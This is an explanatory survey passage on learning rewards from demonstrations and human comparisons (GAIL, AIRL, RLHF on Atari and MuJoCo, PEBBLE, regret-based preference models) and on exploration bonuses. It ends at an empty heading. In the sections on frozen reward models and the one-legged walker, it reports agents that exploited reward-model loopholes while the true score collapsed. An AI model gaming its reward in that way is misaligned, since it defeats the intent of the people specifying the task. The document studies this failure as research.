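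The only things left to learn in this discriminator are the reward and $Z$. The two networks then minimize these losses:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{q}[-\log(1-D)]$$

$$L_q = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log(1-D) - \log D]$$

Dividing $D$ by $1-D$ gives $e^{R}/(Zq)$, so the policy's loss simplifies to

$$L_q = \log Z - \mathbb{E}_q[R(\tau)] - H(q)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the policy's trajectories. With the discriminator fixed, minimizing $L_q$ means maximizing return plus entropy, and the distribution that does this best is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$. Minimizing $L_D$ makes $e^{R}/Z$ equal to $p_E$. When both losses are at their minimum, the policy matches the expert and the reward explains the expert's behaviour as a Boltzmann distribution, which is the maximum-entropy solution.

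Training this GAN is the same computation as guided cost learning, even before training has converged. For a given reward, the value of $Z$ that minimizes $L_D$ is the importance-sampling estimate from guided cost learning, computed on an equal mixture of expert and policy trajectories. When $Z$ has that value and the sampling weights are held constant, the gradient of $L_D$ equals the gradient of the maximum-entropy objective.

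The special discriminator matters because an ordinary one loses information about the reward as training succeeds. The table shows the best discriminator for the three trajectories at two stages of training.

| Return | Expert's probability | $D$ when the policy picks uniformly | $D$ when the policy matches the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

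In the last column, $D$ alone no longer distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. The structured discriminator has the same outputs, but the function $R$ inside it still assigns the trajectories returns of 2, 1 and 0, up to a constant.

### GAIL learns a policy without a reusable reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, deliberately use the ordinary discriminator. They question whether imitation requires the effort of learning a reward, since a reward does not directly specify how to act. Behavioural cloning skips the reward by training a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state, but its errors compound because a small error takes the policy to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it makes larger ones.

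Their alternative compares the two policies by occupancy measure, the discounted number of visits that a policy pays to each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy. Ho and Ermon proved that if inverse reinforcement learning is run without regularizing the reward, so that any reward is allowed, a policy trained on the result has exactly the expert's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore try to match that measure directly. Their method, GAIL, penalizes differences more smoothly than an exact match would, because with limited data an exact match would keep the policy out of every situation missing from the recordings.

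In practice, GAIL trains a discriminator on single state-action pairs. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a loop that samples trajectories from the policy, updates the discriminator, and then updates the policy to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, while limiting how far the policy may move in one step. The discriminator supplies a reward signal during training, but the signal changes with the policy and flattens out at the end. Users keep the policy and discard the discriminator.

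### How AIRL separates the reward from the shaping

A policy is of limited use if the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward that could train a new policy after such a change. Their method, AIRL, starts from the structured discriminator, but applies it to single steps because whole trajectories gave very noisy estimates:

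$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

This method imitates the expert well, but $f$ is a poor reward to reuse. At the optimum $D$ is one half, so $f(s,a)$ equals the log of the expert's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert in a maze goes left around a wall with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, left scores −0.22 and right scores −1.61. These scores stay the same even if somebody moves the wall to block the left side.

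In the maximum-entropy model, that log-probability is also the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. Fu and colleagues used this to divide $f$ into a reward $g$ and a shaping term built from a second function $h$:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

If the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, the advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, so the obvious solution is for $g$ to be the true reward and $h$ the value function. As before, training repeats three steps, which are collecting trajectories, training the discriminator to separate them from the expert's, and improving the policy with $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. This reward equals $f - \log\pi$. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

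Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under several assumptions. The expert must be optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, training must reach its optimum, the environment must be deterministic, and both the true reward and $g$ must depend on the state alone. The environment must also be decomposable, which means that chains of linked states must connect every state to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state.

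The three-state example from the beginning shows why the condition is necessary. From A the agent can only go to B, so nothing links B to the other states. The potential-based bonus in that example adds 4.5 to every move out of A and subtracts 5 from every move out of B. It depends only on the current state, so a state-only $g$ could absorb it without changing the expert's behaviour. If the agent can later also stand still at A, with the usual reward of −1 per step, the bonus in $g$ raises that to 3.5 per step, or 35 in total, while the route to the goal is still worth 8. If standing still had been possible during the demonstrations, A and B would have been linked, and the expert's refusal to stand still would have ruled this reward out.

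Fu and colleagues also prove that a reward must depend only on states if it is to work under all dynamics. This rules out penalties on the action itself, such as the walker's control cost. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps a reward that depends on both state and action. Its shaping potential comes from empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next.

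### What transferred to changed environments

Fu and colleagues first used random environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 in a single state. The state-only version of AIRL recovered this reward. When they changed the transitions, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal, while one trained on a reward that depended on both state and action did only slightly better than random.

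In a larger test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose opening moved from the left side to the right after training. State-only AIRL was the one method that reached the goal consistently. Rewards from the other methods favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The methods learned from an ant running normally, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

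| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| Policy that GAIL learned on the healthy ant | −58.8 |
| Reward from the trajectory-level GAN, states and actions | −44.8 |
| Reward from the trajectory-level GAN, states only | −43.4 |
| Reward from AIRL, states only | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs instead of running sideways as in the demonstrations. None of the other learned rewards got it moving forwards. Still, with AIRL's reward the ant scored only about 41 percent of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward.

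When the training and test environments were the same, the extra structure made little difference. With 50 demonstrations per task, unrestricted AIRL scored 1,239 on the healthy ant and GAIL scored 1,359. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643. Restricting the reward to depend only on the state cut AIRL's half-cheetah score to 892. A designer therefore has to give up some performance in the original environment to get a reward that might still work after the environment changes.

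### Imperfect and unavailable demonstrators

Fu and colleagues trained every expert policy in their experiments on the true reward, then hid that reward from AIRL. This is a clean way to measure reward recovery, but it does not show how well AIRL works with human demonstrators, whose mistakes may not follow the Boltzmann formula.

Learning from a recovered reward can correct an expert's random mistakes, but not consistent ones. In the three-trajectory example, the expert's average return is about 1.58, while an agent trained on the recovered reward without the entropy term will always take the first trajectory and get 2. This works because the model treats the expert's mistakes as noise. If taxi drivers consistently avoid a fast road because they wrongly believe it is congested, the recovered reward will be lower for that road, as if the drivers disliked it. More data from the same drivers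 won't correct this. GAIL has less room to improve on an expert because its objective is to match the expert's behaviour, including the mistakes.

For other tasks, nobody can provide demonstrations. People can guide a robot arm by hand, but nobody can operate all the ant's joints at once. The researchers got their ant demonstrations by training on the true reward, which a user of inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have. A person who cannot produce a gait can often still tell which of two is better, and some later systems combine such comparisons with demonstrations.

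### When the discriminator uses the wrong differences

The discriminator can lower its loss by using any difference between the expert's recordings and the policy's, even one unrelated to the task. Guided cost learning faced a similar risk with camera images. When a person guides the robot arm by hand, the images can differ sharply from those the robot records alone. A discriminator could separate the two by checking whether a person is in the picture, and the resulting reward would not measure how well the robot pours. Finn and colleagues identified this visual mismatch as an obstacle to learning costs from images. Their attempt to use raw pixels failed because too many costs fitted the data, so they used a compressed set of visual features instead.

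Giving the discriminator less information helps, as it did with the taxi model's 22 road features, but someone has to know which information is relevant. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write the reward as code. Like Eureka, it improves its programs by evolutionary search, but it works from expert trajectories. The paper reports accurate rewards and strong policies on MuJoCo robots, BabyAI (a grid world with written instructions) and AndroidWorld (tasks in phone apps). Because the reward is code, a person can read it and delete any condition unrelated to the task.

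### Demonstrations for language models

Language models learn from demonstrations when developers fine-tune them to predict expert-written answers, a form of behavioural cloning. Inferring a reward from the same answers is a newer idea. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives two reasons for doing this. Programs can check answers for only some tasks, and human comparisons are noisy, expensive and sometimes a privacy problem. The survey describes Alignment from Demonstration, a 2024 approach by Sun and van der Schaar that trains the reward model on expert demonstrations instead of comparisons.

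AIRL's theory does not fit text generation well. When a model writes text, the state is everything written so far and each action adds a token, so the dynamics are deterministic and never change. This removes the main reason for separating reward from shaping. The decomposability condition also fails, because each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, and so only one-token continuations of the same text are linked. Demonstrations alone cannot determine how much reward each step of an answer should get, even if they determine which answers are good.

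*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies adversarial training to reasoning, using questions with expert answers as data. The policy writes out its reasoning before it answers. A critic, which also reasons in text, learns to tell the policy's answers from the expert's, while the policy learns to produce answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. Both train by reinforcement learning, and the method needs no task-specific program to check answers. However, expert answers may share a length or format, and a critic that relies on these will reward the policy for copying them.

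*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the examples that the discriminator learns to separate. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning traces and any policy traces that reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are altered copies of the expert's traces and policy traces that reach a different answer. The discriminator trains on these sets for a warm-up period before the policy starts to learn from it. Because the policy's traces appear in both sets, recognising the expert's style is no longer enough to classify the examples. The method requires a way to tell whether two final answers agree, which is easy for a number and much harder for an essay.

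## Learning a reward from human comparisons in Atari and simulated robotics

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between short video clips of the agent, for use on tasks that nobody can demonstrate. Earlier researchers had also learned from human comparisons, but mostly in small environments and often with rewards built from hand-made features. Deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues made the idea practical by asking people about less than 1 percent of the agent's behavior and using a neural network to score the rest.

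### Three processes that run at the same time

The method trains two networks, a policy and a reward model $\hat r$. Three processes run asynchronously in parallel.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of short segments from the recorded trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips.
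3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the person's answers, and the first process starts using the updated model.

The clips last between 1 and 2 seconds. The person can choose either clip, call it a tie, or say that the two can't be compared, in which case the system drops the pair. An answer takes 3 to 5 seconds on average. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what they were looking at, while for longer clips the answer time grew roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which the answer time grew this way. On the robot tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips would have required many more answers for the same result.

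People also gave more consistent answers when they compared clips than when they scored them. On the robot tasks, a model trained on comparisons did much better than one trained to predict each clip's total reward, even when a program supplied the exact totals, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

### How a choice changes the reward model

The reward model never sees a correct reward for any step, so its training has to work backwards from the choices. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sums of predicted reward over the two segments. The Bradley–Terry model turns them into the probability that a person prefers the first:

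$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu \log p + (1-\mu)\log(1-p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose the first segment, 0 if they chose the second, and 0.5 for a tie.

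If the segments score 3 and 1, the predicted probability of choosing the first is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If the person chooses the first, the loss is 0.13 and the reward model barely changes. If they choose the second, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the rewards along the second segment and lowers those along the first.

People sometimes press the wrong key, no matter how much two clips differ. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 percent chance that an answer is random, which changes the probability to $0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.05$, or 0.84. This assumption makes little difference here but a large one when the predicted probability is near 0 or 1.

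| Segment sums | Probability of choosing the first | With the allowance | Loss if the person picks the second | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 2.13 | 1.85 |
| 11 and 1 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The allowance caps the loss at 3.0, and the loss curve is so flat there that a mistake on an obvious pair hardly affects the reward model. Without the allowance, one such mistake would count for as much as dozens of ordinary answers.

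Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation. They also trained several reward models, averaged their predictions, and chose which pairs to show people based on how much the models disagreed.

### What 700 answers could teach a simulated robot

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They compared answers from people with those from a synthetic oracle, a program that always picks the segment with more true reward.

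On eight MuJoCo robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human answers did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from the oracle. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. Agents trained on 1,400 oracle answers slightly outperformed those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest the learned reward was better shaped, because it assigned positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

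The human results rest on less evidence than the synthetic ones. Each comes from a single run, compared with an average of five for the oracle, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the eight tasks. The hired raters followed a written guide rather than their own tastes. For example, it told them to prefer the walker whose centre moved further to the right and to break near-ties by height. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on a rule they have read, one comparison at a time. For the ant, the guide asked for an upright stance first, and the ant trained on human answers did much better than the one trained on the oracle's. The official reward also had an upright bonus, but it was less useful.

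The seven Atari games were harder. The reward model received only the screen image, with the score blacked out, and people gave 5,500 answers per game. With 3,300 oracle answers, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and improved a lot without matching it on Breakout and Space Invaders. Training on human answers often gave about the same results as training on 40 percent fewer oracle answers. With human answers, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

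In the racing game Enduro, comparisons from people produced a better agent than comparisons from the oracle. An agent that drives at random almost never overtakes another car, so the score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true score.

Christiano and colleagues then trained agents on behaviours that had no reward function. They made the comparisons themselves and could judge the results only by watching. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot called the hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Another 800 taught the half-cheetah to run on one leg, and about 1,300 taught an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars.

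### Why the questions have to continue during training

In another test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning and did not update the reward model after that. The results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so the rallies could go on forever.

The early clips come from an untrained agent, which often misses the ball and seldom scores. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing is bad without learning much about winning a point. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no rater has seen, where the reward model has to extrapolate. Asking raters to compare clips of the current behaviour corrects this. The same problem limited guided cost learning, whose reward was reliable only near the situations the robot had sampled.

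### Adding demonstrations in nine Atari games

Human comparisons can't teach a reward model to reward a success that never appears in the clips being compared. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of an expert game tester playing between three and nine episodes of each game. The policy first learns to imitate the tester, then trains on a reward model fitted to comparisons, with the recordings still in its memory. Some runs also included automatic comparisons, which pair a clip of the early agent with one of the tester and mark the tester's as better.

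The team used nine games and up to 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from a synthetic oracle. A person would need about nine hours to make that many comparisons, at the team's assumed rate of 750 per hour. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare and hard to reach, comparisons alone produced no progress.

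The paper gives different counts of the games in which the combined method beat pure imitation. The abstract gives seven of nine, and the discussion gives the same count for about 1,000 comparisons. In the results section, the combined method is ahead in eight games, all except Private Eye, and in six under every condition tested. These counts could all be right if they refer to different amounts of feedback, with six as the cautious figure and eight as the best case.

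Imitation was often easy to beat. The table compares the tester's average score with the scores of two agents that had the recordings. One was trained on the learned reward, using 6,800 oracle comparisons plus the automatic ones, and the other on the game's real score.

| Game | Tester | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
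| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman at Pong and Enduro, but this tester's best Pong score was 0. The agent trained on comparisons also received far less information than the one trained on the real score, since the comparisons covered less than 1 percent of its experience.

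Seaquest has the largest gap. The player's submarine must surface for air, and no agent in the study learned to do this. A small penalty had replaced the end of a game, and the reward for staying down to shoot more enemies outweighed the penalty. The reward model also failed to capture how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies. A comparison between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100, so the model can learn the size of the difference only from pairs that include a reward in between.

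### Exploits of a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested the finished reward models by freezing the best one for each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a fixed reward model might be expected to make training easier than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed, which is over-optimization as defined earlier.

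The original agents had trained on earlier versions of the same models without this result. When one of them found a loophole, clips of it soon appeared in the comparison questions, and the next answers lowered its reward. The real score sometimes dipped for a while before recovering. The researchers found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. A good final score therefore doesn't show that the final reward model is safe to reuse, because the agent was partly kept from exploiting the model's errors by new answers during training.

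### When people and the game disagree

Ibarz and colleagues also hired people to make the comparisons. Human answers produced better agents than the oracle's in only one game, Beamrider, and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 percent of the human answers were wrong. Deliberately adding errors to the oracle's answers at this rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

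Other disagreements came from what the raters valued rather than from mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying does not lower the game's score, and the resulting agent was passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. Raters also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped agents in repetitive behaviour. A flat bonus for entering a halfway state had the same effect in the three-state example.

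### PEBBLE gets more out of each answer

Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that discard experience soon after collecting it, because the rewards stored with old experience become outdated when the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead keeps the experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. An off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from old data, can then reuse all of it.

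PEBBLE also delays the first questions to the rater, because an untrained robot twitches on the floor and comparing two clips of that provides little information. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent trains without a rater, on an intrinsic reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips show more varied behaviour. For later questions, PEBBLE usually picks pairs of clips for which the predicted probability that the rater prefers one over the other is close to one half.

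On three simulated walking and running tasks, 1,400 answers from a synthetic oracle were enough for an agent to perform as well as one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 answers, but it did not match the version trained on the true reward. In a separate test on a four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards improved performance significantly, and the teacher-free start improved it further.

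The researchers then answered the questions themselves. A hopper learned to backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment. The two teams used different simulated tasks and had no common measure of a good backflip, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the improvement. In a more telling case, a walker trained on its benchmark's official reward got the maximum score while using only one leg. The benchmark's designers had apparently not thought to specify two legs, but a person watching the clips notices the problem immediately. With 200 human answers, the walker learned to use both legs.

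### Imperfect simulated teachers

Most of these numbers come from oracles that never make a mistake. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, replaces the perfect oracle with six simulated teachers, five of which imitate a human weakness or habit.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with more true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
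| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both segments are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight |

The myopic teacher gives each step in a segment 0.9 times the weight of the step after it. In a 25-step segment, the first step would count 8 percent as much as the last.

PEBBLE beat the 2017 method in most of the environments, but both often did badly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that can give wrong answers. This weakness is realistic, because the Mistake teacher's error rate is at the top of the range that Ibarz and colleagues observed in people. The 2017 loss allows for a 10 percent chance of a random answer, which would be wrong half the time, so it covers only 5 percent wrong answers, half the Mistake teacher's rate. On the hardest walking task, agents learned more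 from the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties than from the perfect oracle. The oracle always picks a winner, so it gives a trivial difference the same weight as an important one.

All six teachers start from a weighted or unweighted sum of the true rewards in a segment. They are useful for testing how a method handles errors, but not for testing whether people judge segments by adding up reward.

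### Two segments with the same reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often do not judge segments by their total reward. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, and that it starts five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

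Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how much a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return available from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

With no discounting, the value of a state in the example is minus its distance from the goal.

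| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The regret model puts these numbers into the same logistic formula, with low regret as the better result:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1))}}$$

The segment that heads towards the goal now wins with a probability of 0.98.

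When chance plays a part, the general definition compares the value of each state with the value of the action taken there:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards, so no term can be negative. Yu and colleagues reverse this difference in their survey, which would make the worse segment the preferred one under their formula. Regret under the general definition doesn't depend on luck. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even in the clip where the ticket wins, whereas that clip would rank very high by its sum of rewards.

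### What the human experiment tested

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare segments from a delivery game. The agent moves across a grid, gaining 50 points for reaching its destination and losing 50 for running into a sheep. It loses 1 point per step on ordinary road and 2 on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the rewards learned with it produced policies that scored higher on the game's true reward.

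The moves in this game have predictable results, so the experiment does not show whether people ignore luck. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is reasonable for a small delivery game but less so for an ant's gait. It is harder to use, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward that the method is still learning. Knox and colleagues had to approximate them in their experiments.

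Instructions may affect which model fits people's choices. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the interface presents the question. The 2017 raters were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw, which pushes people towards adding up rewards. The Enduro raters still gave credit for progress towards overtaking, as the regret model would predict.

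### What sums of reward leave undetermined

Knox and colleagues also prove that a reward learned with the regret model, from unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The model based on sums lacks this guarantee. In the example, adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty of 1 into a gain of 1. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't change, but the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

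This problem arises only where the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts. Christiano and colleagues removed endings that depended on behaviour from their tasks because, they said, an early end reveals information about the goal. But Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant is part of why fixed-length runs became common practice. In Knox and colleagues' grid worlds, where runs end at the goal, the model based on sums failed badly until they added a workaround.

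A second gap is that comparisons may not reveal how much larger one reward is than another. Suppose that a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives either $w$ or −10 with equal chances. The risk is worth taking only if $w$ is more than 10. A teacher who always picks the larger reward ranks $w$ above 0 and 0 above −10 whether $w$ is 9 or 11, so these rankings can't show whether to take the risk. A version of this problem arose in Seaquest, where the oracle also revealed only which reward was larger.

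Errors in the answers can help here, because people make fewer of them when the difference is large. With Bradley–Terry noise, a teacher would wrongly choose the safe result over the win about 12 times in 100,000 if $w$ is 9 and about 2 times if $w$ is 11. In principle these error rates distinguish the two values, but nobody will collect enough answers about one pair to measure them. Under the regret model, comparing clips of the safe and risky actions is enough, because the teacher tends to prefer the risky action if $w$ is 11, even in the clip where it loses, and the safe action if $w$ is 9.

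### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people do judge by regret, most of the systems in this section have fitted the wrong formula to people's answers. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences. Regret, like reward, is summed over steps, so a network trained to explain regret-based choices with summed reward will learn the negative of each step's regret, which is the optimal advantage $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$.

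In the goal example, the advantage is 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. It is a better training reward than the true one, which is −1 in both directions, because the agent can learn from the reward for a single step whether that step was in the right direction. In theory it is also safe, because each step's advantage equals the true reward plus the change in $V^*$. This makes it a potential-based shaping with the ideal potential, so the best policy stays the same. This may be one reason the 2017 method worked with human answers even if its assumption about people was wrong.

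The comparisons still don't determine the constant, so a network could just as well learn 1.5 for steps towards the goal and −0.5 for steps away. An agent could then walk back and forth forever and gain a point on every round trip. The advantage also depends on the layout of the environment. AIRL's discriminator converges to a similar quantity, and its scores are still higher along the old path after somebody moves the wall. B-Pref does not examine how well learned rewards work when the dynamics change, which Lee and colleagues list among its limitations.

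### Weighted steps, graded answers and rankings

A rater who watches a clip of a robot dropping a cup probably judges it by the drop, not by the average of the clip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) accounts for this with a transformer that gives each step a reward, which can depend on what happened earlier in the segment, and a weight $w_t$ for its importance. The weighted sum $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$ replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula. According to the paper's abstract, the method used real human preferences to solve a variety of control tasks where earlier approaches failed, and the weights picked out critical events. Yu and colleagues report that Verma and Metcalf (2024) take the weights from a network that predicts what the environment will do next.

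Other methods also ask raters how much better one segment is, which provides some of the information about size that a plain choice lacks. One way to use this answer is as a soft label. With a label of 0.75 for "slightly better", the loss is lowest when the two sums differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With a label of 0.95 for "much better", it is lowest when they differ by about 2.9. The designer chooses these labels and so partly determines the scale of the reward. Another way is to require a larger gap between the scores when the rater expresses a strong preference.

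Raters can also put several segments in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to a ranking of $K$ items by treating it as a series of choices, first the best of all, then the best of the rest, and so on:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \succ \cdots \succ \sigma^K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{S_j}}$$

For three segments with sums of 3, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first from all three is 0.84, and the probability of then choosing the second over the third is 0.73. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the two, 0.62. With only two segments, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

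Ranking segments takes more effort than making a single choice but provides more information, since a ranking of four segments gives six pairwise comparisons. Some designers train on these pairs directly instead of using the Plackett–Luce formula, as OpenAI did with ranked texts for InstructGPT.

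## Exploration rewards and Montezuma's Revenge

Agents trained only on human comparisons made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge, and most early agents trained on the game's own score did little better. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between some rewards. An agent has to find a reward by chance before it can learn anything from the score.

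If a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, a random agent finds it about once in a million attempts. If it requires twenty, the agent finds it about once in a trillion. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, a random agent picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. That is often enough for some ordinary agents to reach about 2,500 points reliably, but they don't reach the later rewards. One remedy is to give the agent an intrinsic reward for reaching something new.

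### Counting visits

The simplest bonus of this kind depends on how often the agent has visited a state:

$$b(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. The uncertainty in an estimate also shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least certain.

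In a video game almost every screen differs from the last by a few pixels, so the count is nearly always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a pseudo-count. They train a model that gives each screen a probability $\rho$, show it the screen once more, and read off the new probability $\rho'$. If the model had simply counted $N$ sightings in $n$ screens, $\rho$ would be $N/n$ and $\rho'$ would be $(N+1)/(n+1)$. Solving these two equations gives

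$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

Suppose the model assigns two screens the same probability, 0.01. If one more sighting raises the first to 0.0198 and the second to 0.0110, their pseudo-counts are about 1 and 10. The first screen's probability rose more, so it counts as newer. A screen that resembles familiar ones can have a high pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen it.

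With this bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to travel through 15 of the 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. A later method, from *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), estimates visit counts by training a network to predict random values of +1 and −1 attached to each visit. The average of $N$ such values has a mean square of $1/N$, so the size of the network's prediction indicates the count.

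### Random network distillation

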